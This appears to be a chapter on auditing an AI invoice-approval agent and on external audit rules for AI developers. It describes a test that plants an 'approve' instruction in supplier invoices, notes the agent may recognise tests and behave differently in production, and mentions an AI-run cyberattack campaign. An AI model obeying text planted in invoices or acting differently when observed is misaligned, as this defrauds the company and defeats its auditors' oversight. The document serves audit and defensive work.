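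> This opinion is qualified. Every payment from the euro account for invoices that version 4.2 handled between 1 April and 30 June was approved before it was made, except for six payments totalling €14,300. The auditors checked all 45,612 payments on the bank's adjusted list, so this result has no sampling error. Another 34 payments have no entry in the gateway's log, which was down for two hours on 9 May, but the database server recorded their approvals. The auditors do not know who released the six payments. They did not test the dollar account.

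> Internal audit is unable to conclude whether text in a supplier's invoice could change the agent's decision. The auditors drew 200 of the 2,400 invoices held between 1 April and 30 June and ran them through a copy of version 4.2, with and without an instruction to approve. No decision changed. With 95% confidence, that instruction would release fewer than 1.5% of the held invoices under test conditions. The auditors did not test other instructions, so they have no limit for those. The agent could also often tell test invoices from real ones, so it may act differently in production.

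The limit in the supported opinion is higher than the usual 1% for a clean sample of 299 because the reviewers miss some errors. They found 40 of 50 planted errors, or 80%, so the auditors divided the limit by 0.8. Fifty errors are too few to measure that rate precisely, but if the reviewers find only 70% of errors, the limit is about 1.4%, which is still below 2%, so the conclusion holds.

The qualified opinion concerns management's claim that no payment bypasses the agent, when in fact six did. Reporting the claim only as "contradicted" would be accurate but would leave the board unsure whether the problem was six payments or six thousand. The phrase "except for" is useful only with a number after it, because an opinion that approvals were in order "except for certain items" could cover almost anything.

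The last opinion is cautious despite 200 clean results because management's claim covered all text from suppliers, and the auditors tried only one instruction, on an agent that may have recognised the test. They should state which further tests would support a stronger opinion, such as a wider range of instructions and more realistic invoices. They should also avoid writing that they "found no evidence of manipulation", which is true but sounds like a favourable finding.

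It is better to give the board three opinions than the single overall rating that boards often like. A single rating here would probably be "mostly satisfactory", which would hide the third opinion, the one that would most interest a dishonest supplier.

### Who signs and what the board receives

Ghanem and Al-Bander allow AI systems to gather evidence and suggest hypotheses, but a named person with the authority to withhold the opinion has to sign it. In the payables company, that is the chief audit executive. The signature means little if the executive has read only a summary that another model wrote. Before signing, the executive could trace a few conclusions back to the original records.

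The board should receive the opinions, the three independence grades, a list of the findings with management's response to each, and a list of every record that management or the vendor refused to provide. The report should also state how accurate the reviewers were. In this case, they found 80% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 3% of the clean invoices.

### What triggers a new audit

An opinion about version 4.2 doesn't cover version 4.3, but a full audit after every small edit to the agent's instructions would be impractical. US government agencies have a similar problem with the AI systems they use. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes a "material-model-change trigger". An agency would have to go through a new legal process when an update amounts to amending the rule the system applies.

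If the old version of an AI system held any invoice more than 2% above its order and the new one lets through anything up to 5%, the company's payment policy has changed without anyone deciding to change it. To catch this, the company can run a fixed set of old invoices through each new version and compare the decisions. If the decisions differ more than they do between two runs of the same version, the auditors should draw a new sample. New tools or wider permissions should prompt a review even if the decisions match, because the old invoices don't test them.

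Incidents should also prompt a new audit. Gomez and colleagues list safety incidents, unexpected gains in a model's abilities, and major control failures among the reasons to audit an area more often. After a serious failure, they suggest checking over several cycles that the repair still works. For the payables company, the six unexplained payments would justify this.

Sometimes the risk changes while the system stays the same. In August 2025, Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that criminals carried out with its model. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign carried out mostly by AI. If other companies start to report invoices with hidden instructions, the payables auditors should test for them without waiting for next year's audit plan.

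### Can an internal team be independent?

Internal auditors work for the company they audit, which can make their careers difficult. Reporting to the board reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it, since the board may also prefer good news. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outsiders don't see internal audits as credible or independent. They attribute this partly to differences in how organisations carry out the audits and partly to how rarely organisations share the results.

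Reputation is different from effectiveness, though. Internal auditors can see far more than most outsiders because they can read incident records, watch people work, and return months later to see whether a repair lasted. Gomez and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX, where audits of actual operations found that people systematically failed to follow documented procedures. An outside auditor who had a short contract and saw only the written procedures could easily miss this. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices and no direct access to its systems.

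Ghanem and Al-Bander's model gives a rough idea of the trade-off. It assumes that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds and a hired outside firm reports 90%. The firm would therefore have to find at least two-thirds as many faults as the internal team to report the same number. If restricted access made it find fewer, the company would learn about more faults from its own auditors. But an internal team is probably more likely to keep quiet about faults that would embarrass senior management.

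Hiring an outside firm doesn't fully solve the problem either, because the company still chooses and pays it, and the firm may hope for another contract.

Independent evidence can make up for some of the internal auditors' dependence on management. If an outside witness holds the roots of the log, and the auditors have recorded the seed of their random number generator, another auditor can draw the same 299 approvals and check the answers. An internal auditor who left out an exception would therefore risk discovery. This check doesn't help if management persuaded the auditors never to look at the dollar account, so their dependence is a stronger objection to the choice of what to audit than to the results. An outside reviewer who examines the audit plan and repeats part of the sample would address both problems at modest cost.

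### Outside checks on AI developers

Governments have begun to ask for outside checks, mostly on the companies that build the most capable models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires the least independence. According to Gomez and colleagues, its commitment 8 requires signatories to assign responsibility for assessing how well they manage systemic risks, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Each company can choose who does the assessment, so an internal audit function could do it.

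Illinois has gone further with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and annual independent audits begin on 1 January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audit duty applies to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, though the publicity may matter more than the fine to a company with billions in revenue.

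Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the law with earlier rules in California, New York and the EU, which rely mainly on documents that developers write. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists requirements for auditors' access and for reporting, retaining and publishing results. These requirements address the complaint that outsiders don't see what auditors find. The developer still hires the auditor, so the audit would get a control grade of 2. The audit also concerns compliance, so a developer could pass by faithfully following a weak safety framework.

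New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that the city's definition of an independent auditor covers only who controls the auditor. An auditor could therefore meet the definition while relying on the tool's own model and logs.

Six AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: controls inside each company, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives reports from both. This closely resembles the usual arrangement for internal audit, with an outside firm added. But the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so clean reports from two companies may not mean the same thing.

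The signatories have since agreed on some dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they met on 3 December and agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and "will aim to" have the board committees meet by the same date. These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing, though the accord remains voluntary.

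None of these measures would require an audit of the payables agent. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes the Illinois law as a framework for developers of the most advanced systems, and the payables company only rents a model. If the law covers its vendor, the company may be able to read the published audit results from 2028 and consider them when it renews the contract.
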